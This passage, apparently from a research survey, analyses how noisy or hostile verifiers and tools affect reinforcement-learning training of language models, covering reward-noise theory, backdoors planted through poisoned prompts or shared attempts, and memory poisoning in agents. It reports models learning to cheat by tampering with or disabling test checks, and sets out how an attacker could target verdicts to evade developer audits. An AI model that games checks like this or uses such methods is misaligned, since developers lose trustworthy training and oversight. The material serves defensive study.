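If an attempt at a task is wrong with probability p, the mean reward is q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p, and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct attempt has an expected advantage of (TPR − q)/σ, and a wrong one has (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ, where J = TPR − FPR. In the corrupted group above, the verifier passed none of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 and J/σ is about −1.03. This matches the average advantages in that group, which are −0.77 for the correct attempts and +0.26 for the wrong ones.

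The next step is to find how this gap changes p. The update shifts the log-odds of a wrong attempt by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap, and converting log-odds back into a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate of η, the result is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Every quantity on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p changes. Wrong attempts become rarer if J is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If J is zero, p changes only by chance.

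As long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which are the "rate" and "fate" of the title. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but that estimate fits the middle of training better than the end. If the verifier passes 25% of wrong attempts and fails 25% of correct ones, the equation gives exactly half the normal learning speed when half the attempts are wrong, and less than a quarter when only 4% are wrong. Gaining the last few points of accuracy would therefore take much more than double the usual number of steps.

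The equation also idealises training by assuming small steps and an error rate that depends only on whether an attempt is correct. It leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Rad and colleagues show that this penalty changes the conclusion. With the penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong attempts that depends on J, so a noisier verifier leaves the model worse off however long it trains. The penalty does prevent total collapse when J is negative.

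A verifier, honest or hostile, can reinforce only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Dishonest annotators faced the same obstacle in RLHF.

When a task has several correct solutions, the analysis predicts that the one the model used most at the start will displace the others. When J is negative, the equations imply that the most common wrong approach will displace the other wrong ones in the same way. An attacker who reversed all verdicts would therefore have little control over what the model learned. An attacker gains much more control by passing only the wrong attempts that share a chosen pattern, as in the eight-attempt example.

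### Testing the threshold on programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python. They used 10,239 training problems, eight attempts per problem and no penalty for drift. Unit tests gave the true verdicts, and the researchers reversed some of them at random, at set rates. After 1,410 training steps, they measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. The model solved about 12.8% before training. The false negative rate in the table is the share of correct attempts that the verifier failed.

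| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The claim about the final outcome is less certain because training stopped before any noisy run matched the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on what longer training would have done.

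The collapse at the bottom of the table is also much larger than the equation predicts. A verifier with a J of −0.1 is only slightly worse than a coin toss, and it should push the model down more slowly than a J of 0.3 pushes it up. Yet the model lost nearly all its ability to do the task, while the runs at 0.3 gained two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and automatically score zero. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

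At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result on the final phase of training, but that result favours a verifier with no false negatives, which did worse here. The speed equation explains the difference better. About 87% of attempts were wrong at the start, so a high false positive rate produced many false passes, while a high false negative rate only hid some of the few successes. False passes are therefore most damaging on hard tasks, where most attempts fail.

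### How much noise training tolerates

Two results from 2025 had suggested that this kind of training hardly needs correct rewards. Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on answers labelled as wrong, and it came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and their model still scored 72.02% on the same test, compared with 75.85% without the reversals.

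Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both. They inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the dataset of Shao and colleagues and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and the checking software had failed to match some equivalent answers. To screen the whole set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with those lists using software and a second model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

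Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned set scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong answers were unusually easy to learn because they were mistakes the model already tended to make. The average reward during training was 149% higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. The training also made the model's answers less varied. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

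Zhu and Kang object to the other result because Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas a real verifier with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. This objection does not refute the finding, but it limits how far the finding applies in practice. To show the effect of real errors, Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Five larger models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals.

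Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached the opposite headline conclusion. They trained models on 374 small Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated them on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed. They corrupted 10% of the results in four ways. The table gives each model's best score, as the average share of tests passed.

| What the researchers reversed | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
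|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| All results for a task, across all attempts | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| One test, across all attempts | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| All tests for a single attempt | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Single test results | 87.5% | 85.4% |

An early version of the paper concluded that training tolerates noise of up to 15% and that the type of noise does not matter. The table supports the first claim only for noise that affects all attempts at a task together. Corrupting individual attempts or results lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points at a rate of only 10%, although several of these figures come from a single run.

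The difference makes sense in terms of advantages. When the verifier reverses a whole group, every advantage changes sign, so the model steps in exactly the opposite direction. If this happens 10% of the time, the average step is still 80% of the correct one. Reversing individual attempts at the same rate also leaves J at 0.8, but it distorts the comparison between attempts in a group. For example, one false pass in a group with seven failures receives an advantage of +2.65.

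Plesner and colleagues claim less in the revised version, where they say that they have not established a general accuracy threshold or shown that training withstands persistent errors. In a larger set of runs with Qwen3 8B and whole-group noise, scores late in training stayed within about 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20% and fell by about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Plesner and colleagues also note that the noise never affected the 0.25 deduction for badly formatted answers. Some of the improvement under noise may come from learning the format.

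### Where the findings conflict

The two papers' headline claims conflict more than their measurements do. At a 10% error rate, Zhu and Kang found an average loss of 1.5 points, and Plesner and colleagues found losses of 0.5 and 1.5 points with whole-group noise. The tasks and scores differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but at low noise rates the disagreement is largely about whether such a loss matters.

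Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, compare 58 studies of verifier errors and argue that most of the apparent conflicts between them come from mixing different kinds of error. Random errors, which do not depend on what an attempt contains, mostly slow learning, though they also lower the final score when there is a fixed training budget or a penalty for drift. Systematic errors recur whenever an attempt or a task has a particular property. If the model can learn to produce that property, it can exploit the error, and training may stall or collapse. Accuracy tends to decline gradually when the model cannot produce the property, as with a wrong answer key.

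This accounts for much of the dispute, since Plesner and colleagues mostly used random errors that changed each time a task was repeated, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that stayed wrong. The distinction leaves some results unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending heavily on the model. Part of that range may come from their training set-up, because restoring a common limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points.

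Researchers still disagree about why random rewards sometimes help. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations include the limit on update size and the model's existing strength. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so some of the apparent robustness to false rewards may be specific to those models and the benchmarks familiar to them.

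Developers also get conflicting advice about which errors to remove first. Rad and colleagues recommend measuring J, while the early version of the paper by Plesner and colleagues recommended precision, the share of passed attempts that are correct. The revised version withdraws that recommendation. The paper's experiment with unequal error rates could not settle the question, because swapping the false positive and false negative rates left the distribution of advantages unchanged for correctly formatted groups.

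In a more worrying experiment from the same paper, Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with language model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers did not identify what the model was doing to earn higher rewards from the smaller judge. But a developer would see the same pattern if an attacker's test runner were rewarding the wrong behaviour.

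### Correcting the rewards or the labels

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, simple arithmetic can remove the bias. The standard "backward" correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) ÷ J

Suppose the verifier passes 80% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, for a pass and −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.14, for a fail. A correct attempt then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Individual rewards are still noisy, and dividing by a smaller J makes them noisier. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

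A "forward" correction by Cai and colleagues needs only the false negative rate. The developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected attempts to a second, small verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the artificial errors depended on an answer's format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

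Both corrections assume that the error rate is the same for all correct attempts and the same for all wrong ones. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption, because it makes the verifier wrong every time on some questions and never on others. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, which a developer would not normally know, and it still did not consistently improve results. On the database task, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data, and one model did significantly worse than with no correction.

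The researchers also tried four training algorithms with other changes, such as skipping groups in which all attempts earn the same reward. With half of the labels wrong, every method tested, including the forward correction, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with correct labels.

Refining the labels worked better because it removes the errors. In the database experiment, one researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it independently. This was feasible with 600 examples, but it requires a trustworthy reviewer and enough time. Xu and colleagues reduced the work by using a small model to re-examine only the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. But the method assumes that the harmful errors are false rejections, and it would miss any attempt that a hostile test runner had falsely passed.

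Even if a developer corrects every test in the dataset, a hostile test runner can still misreport the results. Re-scoring helps only if a different program that the attacker does not control runs the tests again.

### Why random noise understates an attacker

An attacker can choose which verdicts to falsify. As an illustrative calculation, suppose that a hostile test runner has a J of 0.90 on 98% of tasks, like an ordinary imperfect verifier, and reverses every verdict on the other 2%, where J is −1. The average is

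0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.862

A developer who measured an average J of about 0.86 would expect training to go slightly more slowly than at 0.90, and might not be able to tell the two values apart in a small sample. But on the targeted 2% of tasks, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts every incorrect one. The equation from *Rate or Fate?* applies to each task separately, so a high average does not protect the tasks where J is negative. Those tasks are protected only to the extent that what the model learns on the other tasks carries over to them, and an attacker would look for tasks where it does not.

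Ordinary checks are weak against this. If the developer re-scored 100 tasks chosen at random, the sample would have a 13% chance of including no targeted tasks. If the model came to fail every targeted task but nothing else changed, its overall score on a test with the same mix of tasks would fall by at most 2 points. Plesner and colleagues counted a loss of that size as tolerable in the early version of their paper.

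Reward correction would make the problem slightly worse. Suppose the verifier's ordinary errors are 5% in each direction. The average error rate across all tasks, including the targeted ones, is then 6.9% in each direction if all tasks are equally difficult. The backward correction would raise the reward for a pass from 1 to (1 − 0.069) ÷ 0.862, or about 1.08. The targeted wrong attempts would also earn this higher reward, because the formula treats their passes as mostly genuine.

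Averages can also mislead because the false positive rate changes as the model learns. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct attempts and, by mistake or design, every wrong attempt with a certain feature. If 2% of wrong attempts have the feature at first, J is 0.93. If the model learns to put the feature into all its wrong attempts, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.05, even though the verifier's rule has not changed.

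In controlled arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues observed the kind of failure that Gupta and Joshi describe. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how common the rewarded feature was at the start and how much advantage it gave, whereas random noise has no such feature for the model to learn.

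False positives do not always lead to this. Gupta and Joshi also describe training with incomplete Python tests, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points without affecting accuracy on other problems. The false passes did not become more common over 800 steps, and the model apparently did not learn a general way to exploit them. An attacker would try to avoid that outcome by reliably rewarding a feature that the model already produces fairly often.

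Poisoned fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable to false rewards later. Khalifa and colleagues, also covered in the synthesis, fine-tuned six models on traces of which only 1.2% contained cheating on the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without the poisoned fine-tuning also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. Sanderson and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model, but Khalifa and colleagues tested few models and the effect was not consistent across them.

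Using a trusted verifier on only some training steps gives limited protection. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using one on every tenth step meant that the attack delayed learning instead of stalling it. Preventing collapse took a trusted verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded feature. A developer who occasionally replaces the test runner with a trusted one might slow an attack without removing the behavior it trains into the model.

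### False observations with an honest reward

The threshold for J does not apply directly to a hostile lookup tool, because the tool gives the agent false observations but does not corrupt the reward. What the agent learns from those observations matters instead.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and other details with six tools and then writes an itinerary. A separate evaluation checks whether the itinerary is consistent and fits the customer's budget and preferences. They first fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 1,198 successful traces, then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 requests.

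During reinforcement learning, each tool call failed at random with a fixed probability of up to 10%, returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The reward was not corrupted, and the final test used tools that always worked, so any difference reflected what the model had learned. Performance was fairly stable when up to 5% of calls failed. At 10%, training was slower and more erratic, and the finished agent's success rate was clearly lower.

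Raising the failure rate from 5% to 10% affects many more attempts, because each itinerary takes many tool calls. The traces used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2 calls. If attempts during reinforcement learning were about as long, 38% of them would meet at least one failure at the 5% rate and 62% at the 10% rate. Wu and colleagues similarly explain the decline by saying that failures stop the agent from completing its task, which leaves the training algorithm fewer successes to reinforce.

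This shows that faulty observations can leave lasting damage even when every reward is correct, but it is weaker evidence about deliberately false information. An error message indicates that something went wrong, so the agent can try again or use another tool, and random failures favour no particular behaviour. A false hotel price looks like any other price, so the agent has no reason to retry and builds the rest of the itinerary around the error.

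What the agent would learn from the false price depends on where the verifier gets its facts. If the verifier uses a trusted copy of the hotel data, the itinerary may break the budget and fail, and training then discourages relying on the tool, as with the broken package in the coding example. If the verifier reads the same hostile database, the false price passes the check and training reinforces relying on the tool. Wu and colleagues tested neither case.

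Neither they nor the groups that studied noisy verifiers trained an agent online while one of its tools was set up to return plausible false answers. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and write that training studies of verification in agent tasks "do not yet exist". Their survey concerns verifiers, so it might not have covered an experiment with a search engine or lookup tool that returned false answers. For agents, they found only audits of finished environments. In one, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. In another, agents built on 13 leading models exploited weaknesses in scripted graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

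Those audits matter for a lookup tool as well as a test runner. If wrong code can pass uncorrupted tests on more than a quarter of tasks, the owner of a lookup tool may only need to recommend a faulty package that the tests fail to catch. Researchers could use Wu and colleagues' set-up to measure whether an agent would learn to prefer such a package, and keep preferring it after the developer disconnected the tool. The tool would return false recommendations instead of error messages, some chosen at random and some always favouring the same product. The researchers would then test the trained agent with an uncorrupted tool.

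## Backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

A backdoor needs a reward that favours one behaviour in one kind of context and doesn't affect the rest of training. A verifier that makes errors of every kind tends to make an agent worse in general, which a developer will probably notice. Because the model writes its own answers in reinforcement learning, the attacker also has to wait until it happens to produce the answer they want to reward.

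Two research groups have planted unwanted behaviour through GRPO while the verifier worked correctly, one by adding prompts and the other by contributing finished attempts. Neither used a hostile tool, so we can only infer whether one could do the same.

### How a rare behaviour becomes common

Suppose that, for a certain kind of request, a model gives the attacker's desired response 1% of the time, and only that response earns a reward. About 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one such response, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. When the response appears exactly once in a group, it gets a large advantage of +2.65. The response then becomes slightly more common, so more groups contain it.

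Growth is slow at first. In the equation from *Rate or Fate?*, the speed of growth is proportional to [s(1 − s)]^1.5, where s is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, so growth is about 127 times faster at 50% than at 1%. A behaviour that climbs from 1% to 50% spends nearly three quarters of the climb's duration below 10%, where a developer who reads a few samples could easily miss it. Reaching 50% from 0.1% would take about three times as long as from 1%.

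Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a related result for an idealised GRPO that finds the best possible policy in every round. Responses that the verifier accepts become more likely than in the reference model if their probability starts above zero. The size of the increase depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. By Mroueh's formula, a response that starts at 1% settles near 100% if β is 1 but at about 3% if β is 5. The proof depends only on whether the verifier accepts a response, so it covers accepted responses that are unwanted as well as those that are correct.

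Real training runs are less regular. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which models could cheat on coding tasks, and noted when the models cheated on at least half of their attempts. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. Task order, learning rate and chance all affected the timing, and sampling more attempts per task made it earlier. A better ordering of the same tasks allowed 96.6% more training before cheating reached that level. An attacker who doesn't know these settings can't predict how fast a rewarded behaviour will spread.

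If a model never shows the behaviour, something has to introduce it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can do so by accident. The teacher model occasionally cheated on arithmetic tasks by tampering with the files that defined or checked them, and a filter for successful traces kept those examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these traces almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but its cheating rate ended above 96%. When it cheated, it nearly always disabled the check, while a smaller model that discovered cheating without such examples changed the target number instead. This suggests that the fine-tuning examples determined how the model cheated and reinforcement learning determined how often, although the comparison is between two different models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated despite being fine-tuned on the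 same examples.

Khalifa and colleagues also argue that the share of cheating examples matters, whereas in the 250-document study it was the number that mattered. Their test cannot separate the two, because they kept the dataset at 2,000 examples, so the number and the share rose together.

*ReShift* (2026), an attack on models that read images and text, deliberately combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tunes the model to link a trigger to the attacker's answer, and starts reinforcement learning only once the model gives that answer reliably.

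### Keeping the behaviour in one context

The calculations above treat each context separately, but a model uses the same weights in all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the effects of sharing weights in a model with about 102,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model solved 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

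Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted. After training, the share fell to 2.5% if the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. If it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0%, although single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. In a version that sampled eight attempts per problem, as GRPO normally does, a wrong answer became less common if it was accepted on fewer than roughly a quarter of the problems, and more common above that threshold. Training on problems where an answer is rejected makes it less likely on every problem, while training on problems where it is accepted makes it more likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model.

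This is less of an obstacle than it seems for an attacker who wants a narrow backdoor, because a problem the model never gets wrong provides no failures to learn from. Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule that, on other problems, training makes a behaviour more common if the share of its occurrences that the verifier accepts is larger than the model's overall pass rate. Suppose the verifier accepts a behaviour on 2% of tasks. If the behaviour occurs equally often on all tasks, training will suppress it almost from the start, but if 95% of its occurrences fall on those tasks, training will keep making it more common until the model's overall pass rate reaches 95%.

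The rule leaves out other effects that were about as large in the experiment, and nobody has tested it on a full-sized language model. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning can most easily plant behaviour that rarely occurs outside the chosen context. Importing a package for reading dates would be an example, because the coding agent has little reason to import it elsewhere.

### A backdoor from 200 prompts

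Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, used 200 poisoned prompts to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. They mixed these prompts into about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, so on average about 2% of the data was poisoned. They did not change the verifier, the rewards or the model's responses.

Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary task with a harmful request so that a model that refused the request usually left the task unanswered too. The verifier checked only the answer to the task, so it rewarded many of the attempts that complied and none of the refusals. This difference in reward could train the models to comply more often because they already complied occasionally. When the researchers stopped selecting prompts that produced a mix of successes and failures, the attack became about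 31% less effective.

The table gives attack success rates with the trigger present for models trained on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

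Ordinary test scores did not reveal the poisoning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 65.0% of the test problems after poisoned training and 64.7% after clean training, and the Llama model solved 38.1% and 37.9%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores were within half a point of those of the cleanly trained models. However, even the untouched models scored only 28% to 38% on this safety measure, so it may not detect small changes. As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset, and 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes.

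The rates count a request as a success if at least one of eight responses was harmful. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rate of 67.1% means that a single response was harmful between 13% and 67% of the time, depending on how the harmful responses were spread over the requests. The abstract's claim that the trigger degrades safety by 73% on average is hard to reconcile with the results, which show an average rise of about 55 percentage points across all models and tasks.

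The trigger was a long passage of instructions that untrained models already obeyed 9% to 25% of the time by the same measure. Training made those instructions far more effective, much as it did with the injected instructions in *Malice in Agentland*. This leaves open whether reinforcement learning could link a harmful action to a neutral feature of a task, such as a request that involves dates.

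Guo and colleagues also compared their backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning, using 200 poisoned examples for each. The fine-tuned backdoor succeeded more often on requests like those in training (78.8% against 68.9%). On harmful agent and coding tasks that differed from the training data, it succeeded only 38.9% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the backdoor planted through reinforcement learning. Poisoned human feedback, which Sanderson and colleagues combined with fine-tuning, was the hardest to exploit.

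Four defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. One adds a learned suffix to the prompt, and another adds a plain safety reminder. CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model and replaces suspicious tokens. CROW fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples to make its internal activations more consistent from layer to layer. CleanGen and CROW reduced the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5% respectively, but the other backdoor still succeeded 57.0% and 61.0% of the time.

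The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning changes how the model makes decisions, while fine-tuning creates a shallow association. The experiment can't establish this, because the fine-tuned backdoor was triggered by a single odd word rather than a long set of instructions. Long instructions might carry over to new tasks and resist these defences whichever way the model learned them. None of the four defences screens the training prompts, although the poisoned prompts contained openly harmful requests and the researchers concede that their length makes them easier to detect.

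The attacker controlled 200 tasks and their known answers. The owner of a lookup tool or test runner normally cannot choose what the agent trains on, unless the developer generates tasks from the tool's content, for instance by turning database records into questions. Otherwise, the agent sees a tool's text only after calling the tool, and it may make different calls in two attempts at the same task. The finding that also applies to tools is that a correct verifier can reinforce harmful behaviour it does not check for, if that behaviour accompanies success.

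### Poisoned attempts in shared training

In decentralised GRPO, several participants train copies of a model, or different models, on the same kind of task. They share their attempts as text. Each participant then scores all the attempts and updates its own model as though that model had written them. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested what a dishonest participant could teach the others' models.

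In the main experiments, which used models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of four participants was malicious and supplied a quarter of the attempts. The attacker could not change the rewards, but could submit attempts with a correct final answer and an unwanted addition. The verifier checked the format and the answer, and GRPO gave the addition the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. The table shows what the honest models learned and how two defences performed.

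| Attack | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | Nearly 100% of attempts within 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Import the attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Get one particular sum wrong | About 90% | Did not stop it | Worked only after iteration 50 |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

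The probability check requires all participants to have the same model. Each participant runs the incoming attempts through its own copy and rejects any that contain a token outside the 50 most likely at that point. A wrong digit can easily be among those 50, and the long answers came from the model itself, so every token in them was plausible.

The judge is a separate 14-billion-parameter model that reads each attempt and sets its reward to zero if it looks malicious. When it reasoned before deciding, it accepted 3.75% of the attempts with the inserted phrase, compared with 86% when it gave only a verdict. It also accepted only about 75% of honest, high-quality solutions, so the developer loses good training data. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of the attempts with the phrase. No judge stopped the long answers, because they were correct and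 relevant. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task, and leave attackers who adapt to the defences to future work.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model is a poor substitute. Blagoev and colleagues found that it gave little protection and slowed honest learning. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a strong penalty kept training from suppressing wrong answers that were rarely accepted, and it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a coding model came to cheat in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. A stronger penalty suppressed the cheating but also limited what the model learned, keeping its accuracy within three points of the untrained model's.

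Most of these attacks were not backdoors, because the phrase and the long answers appeared everywhere, without a trigger. The wrong sum came closest to being one, since it affected only problems in which that sum arose. The attacker's own solutions contained the error but still ended with the correct answer, whereas the honest models often carried the error through to a wrong answer. Once the judge rejected most of the attacker's solutions, the models' own failures may have removed the error.

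A tool does not normally have this attacker's control, because training treats its replies as observations and masks them from the loss. But if a developer collects rollouts through a program that relays the model's own output, such as the gateway software in the LiteLLM incidents, that program could alter the model's attempts. A developer who keeps the model's weights could run the probability check on the rollouts the program returns.

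The code-library attack is nearly the same as the package example from the start of this subject. It shows that GRPO will spread an attacker's import through correct programs even when the verifier works properly. The important difference is that the attacker wrote those programs, whereas the owner of a lookup tool would have to get the model to write them.

### What a hostile tool would need

A tool must be able to recognise a context to reward a behaviour only in that context. The lookup tool could tell from the agent's queries when a task involved dates, but it could not tell, for example, whether a task came from a particular company unless the query or the connection revealed this.

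The tool also has to detect what the agent did in order to reward it. A test runner receives the submitted code, so it can look for the attacker's package. The lookup tool receives only queries, so it would have to infer the agent's choice from later calls or from downloads of the package.

The harder requirement is that attempts at the same task receive different rewards. If all eight attempts import the package and pass, every advantage is zero. Suppose instead that four of the eight are correct and one of those four uses the package. An uncompromised test runner gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1. A hostile runner that passes only the attempt with the package gives that attempt +2.65 and the other three correct attempts −0.38. Every program the hostile runner passes is correct, so a developer would have to re-run the rejected attempts to find the fault.

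The lookup tool has much less influence. If two of eight attempts use the package and only those two pass, the advantages of the two kinds of attempt differ by 2.31. If a genuine verifier passes 70% of attempts with the package and 50% of those without it, the average difference is about 0.40. If the package is only as good as the alternatives, the average difference is zero, and training reinforces it in successful attempts as much as it discourages it in failed ones. In the code-library attack, the import coincided with success because the attacker's programs were correct and many of the honest ones were not. A lookup tool would have to create a similar link, either by being especially helpful when the agent uses the package or by being unhelpful when it doesn't. Being unhelpful would lower the agent's scores on those tasks.

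Getting enough chances to plant a backdoor is less of an obstacle. The experiment by Guo and colleagues used 200 prompts with eight attempts each, over five passes through the data, for a total of 8,000 attempts. A tool that agents call in 2% of a similar run's tasks would have about as many chances. The tool can also make a rare behaviour more common by suggesting it, which a dishonest annotator in RLHF could not do at the reinforcement stage.

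But a behaviour learned from a tool's suggestions is tied to that tool. An agent that has learned to import whatever the lookup tool recommends may stop doing so when the recommendations stop. No published experiment has tested whether a tool's replies, combined with an uncorrupted reward, could instead tie the behaviour to a lasting feature of the agent's tasks, such as the file paths that Hu and colleagues used.

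An attacker can achieve some goals without a trigger. A search tool that answers only part of each query could teach an agent to make more calls than necessary, because only the attempts that keep querying succeed. If the tool's owner charges by the call, the owner profits from that habit for as long as the agent uses the tool. A judge that reads the traces would find only correct work that took longer than it should.

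## Agents that store lessons from tool output, 2026

A backdoor in a model's weights requires a training run, but agents that keep notes from one task to the next can also learn bad behavior without one. A false result from a tool can therefore keep affecting an agent after the tool is gone, even if the developer never trains on it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of lasting memory. In the coding example, a factual memory might record that a certain package is the standard choice for reading dates. An experience memory might record that the agent used the package once and the tests passed. A procedural memory, usually called a skill, might list the steps for any task involving dates, starting with installing the package. Skills are the most useful target for an attacker because the agent follows them as instructions.

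### How a false result becomes a rule

Suppose the agent asks the lookup tool for help with dates. The tool recommends the attacker's package and calls it the safest choice for mixed date formats. The agent installs the package, and the tests pass. When the agent reviews the task afterwards, it sees that it chose this package and the tests passed, so it writes a rule to use the package for work with dates.

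A week later, another task involves dates. The agent searches its notes, finds the rule and installs the package without calling the lookup tool, which the developer may have disconnected by then. The rule reads like the agent's own conclusion, although it is based on the tool's output and one set of passing tests. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same danger: an agent can store the result of an interaction and use it after the original input is gone.

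Dash and colleagues describe four occasions on which agents write to memory: when incoming text contains an instruction to remember something, when the agent's standing instructions require it to save anything useful, when it has to summarise a long session because its context is full, and when it turns a finished task into a skill. Any of the last three can preserve a false recommendation from a lookup tool, even if the tool's output contains no suspicious command.

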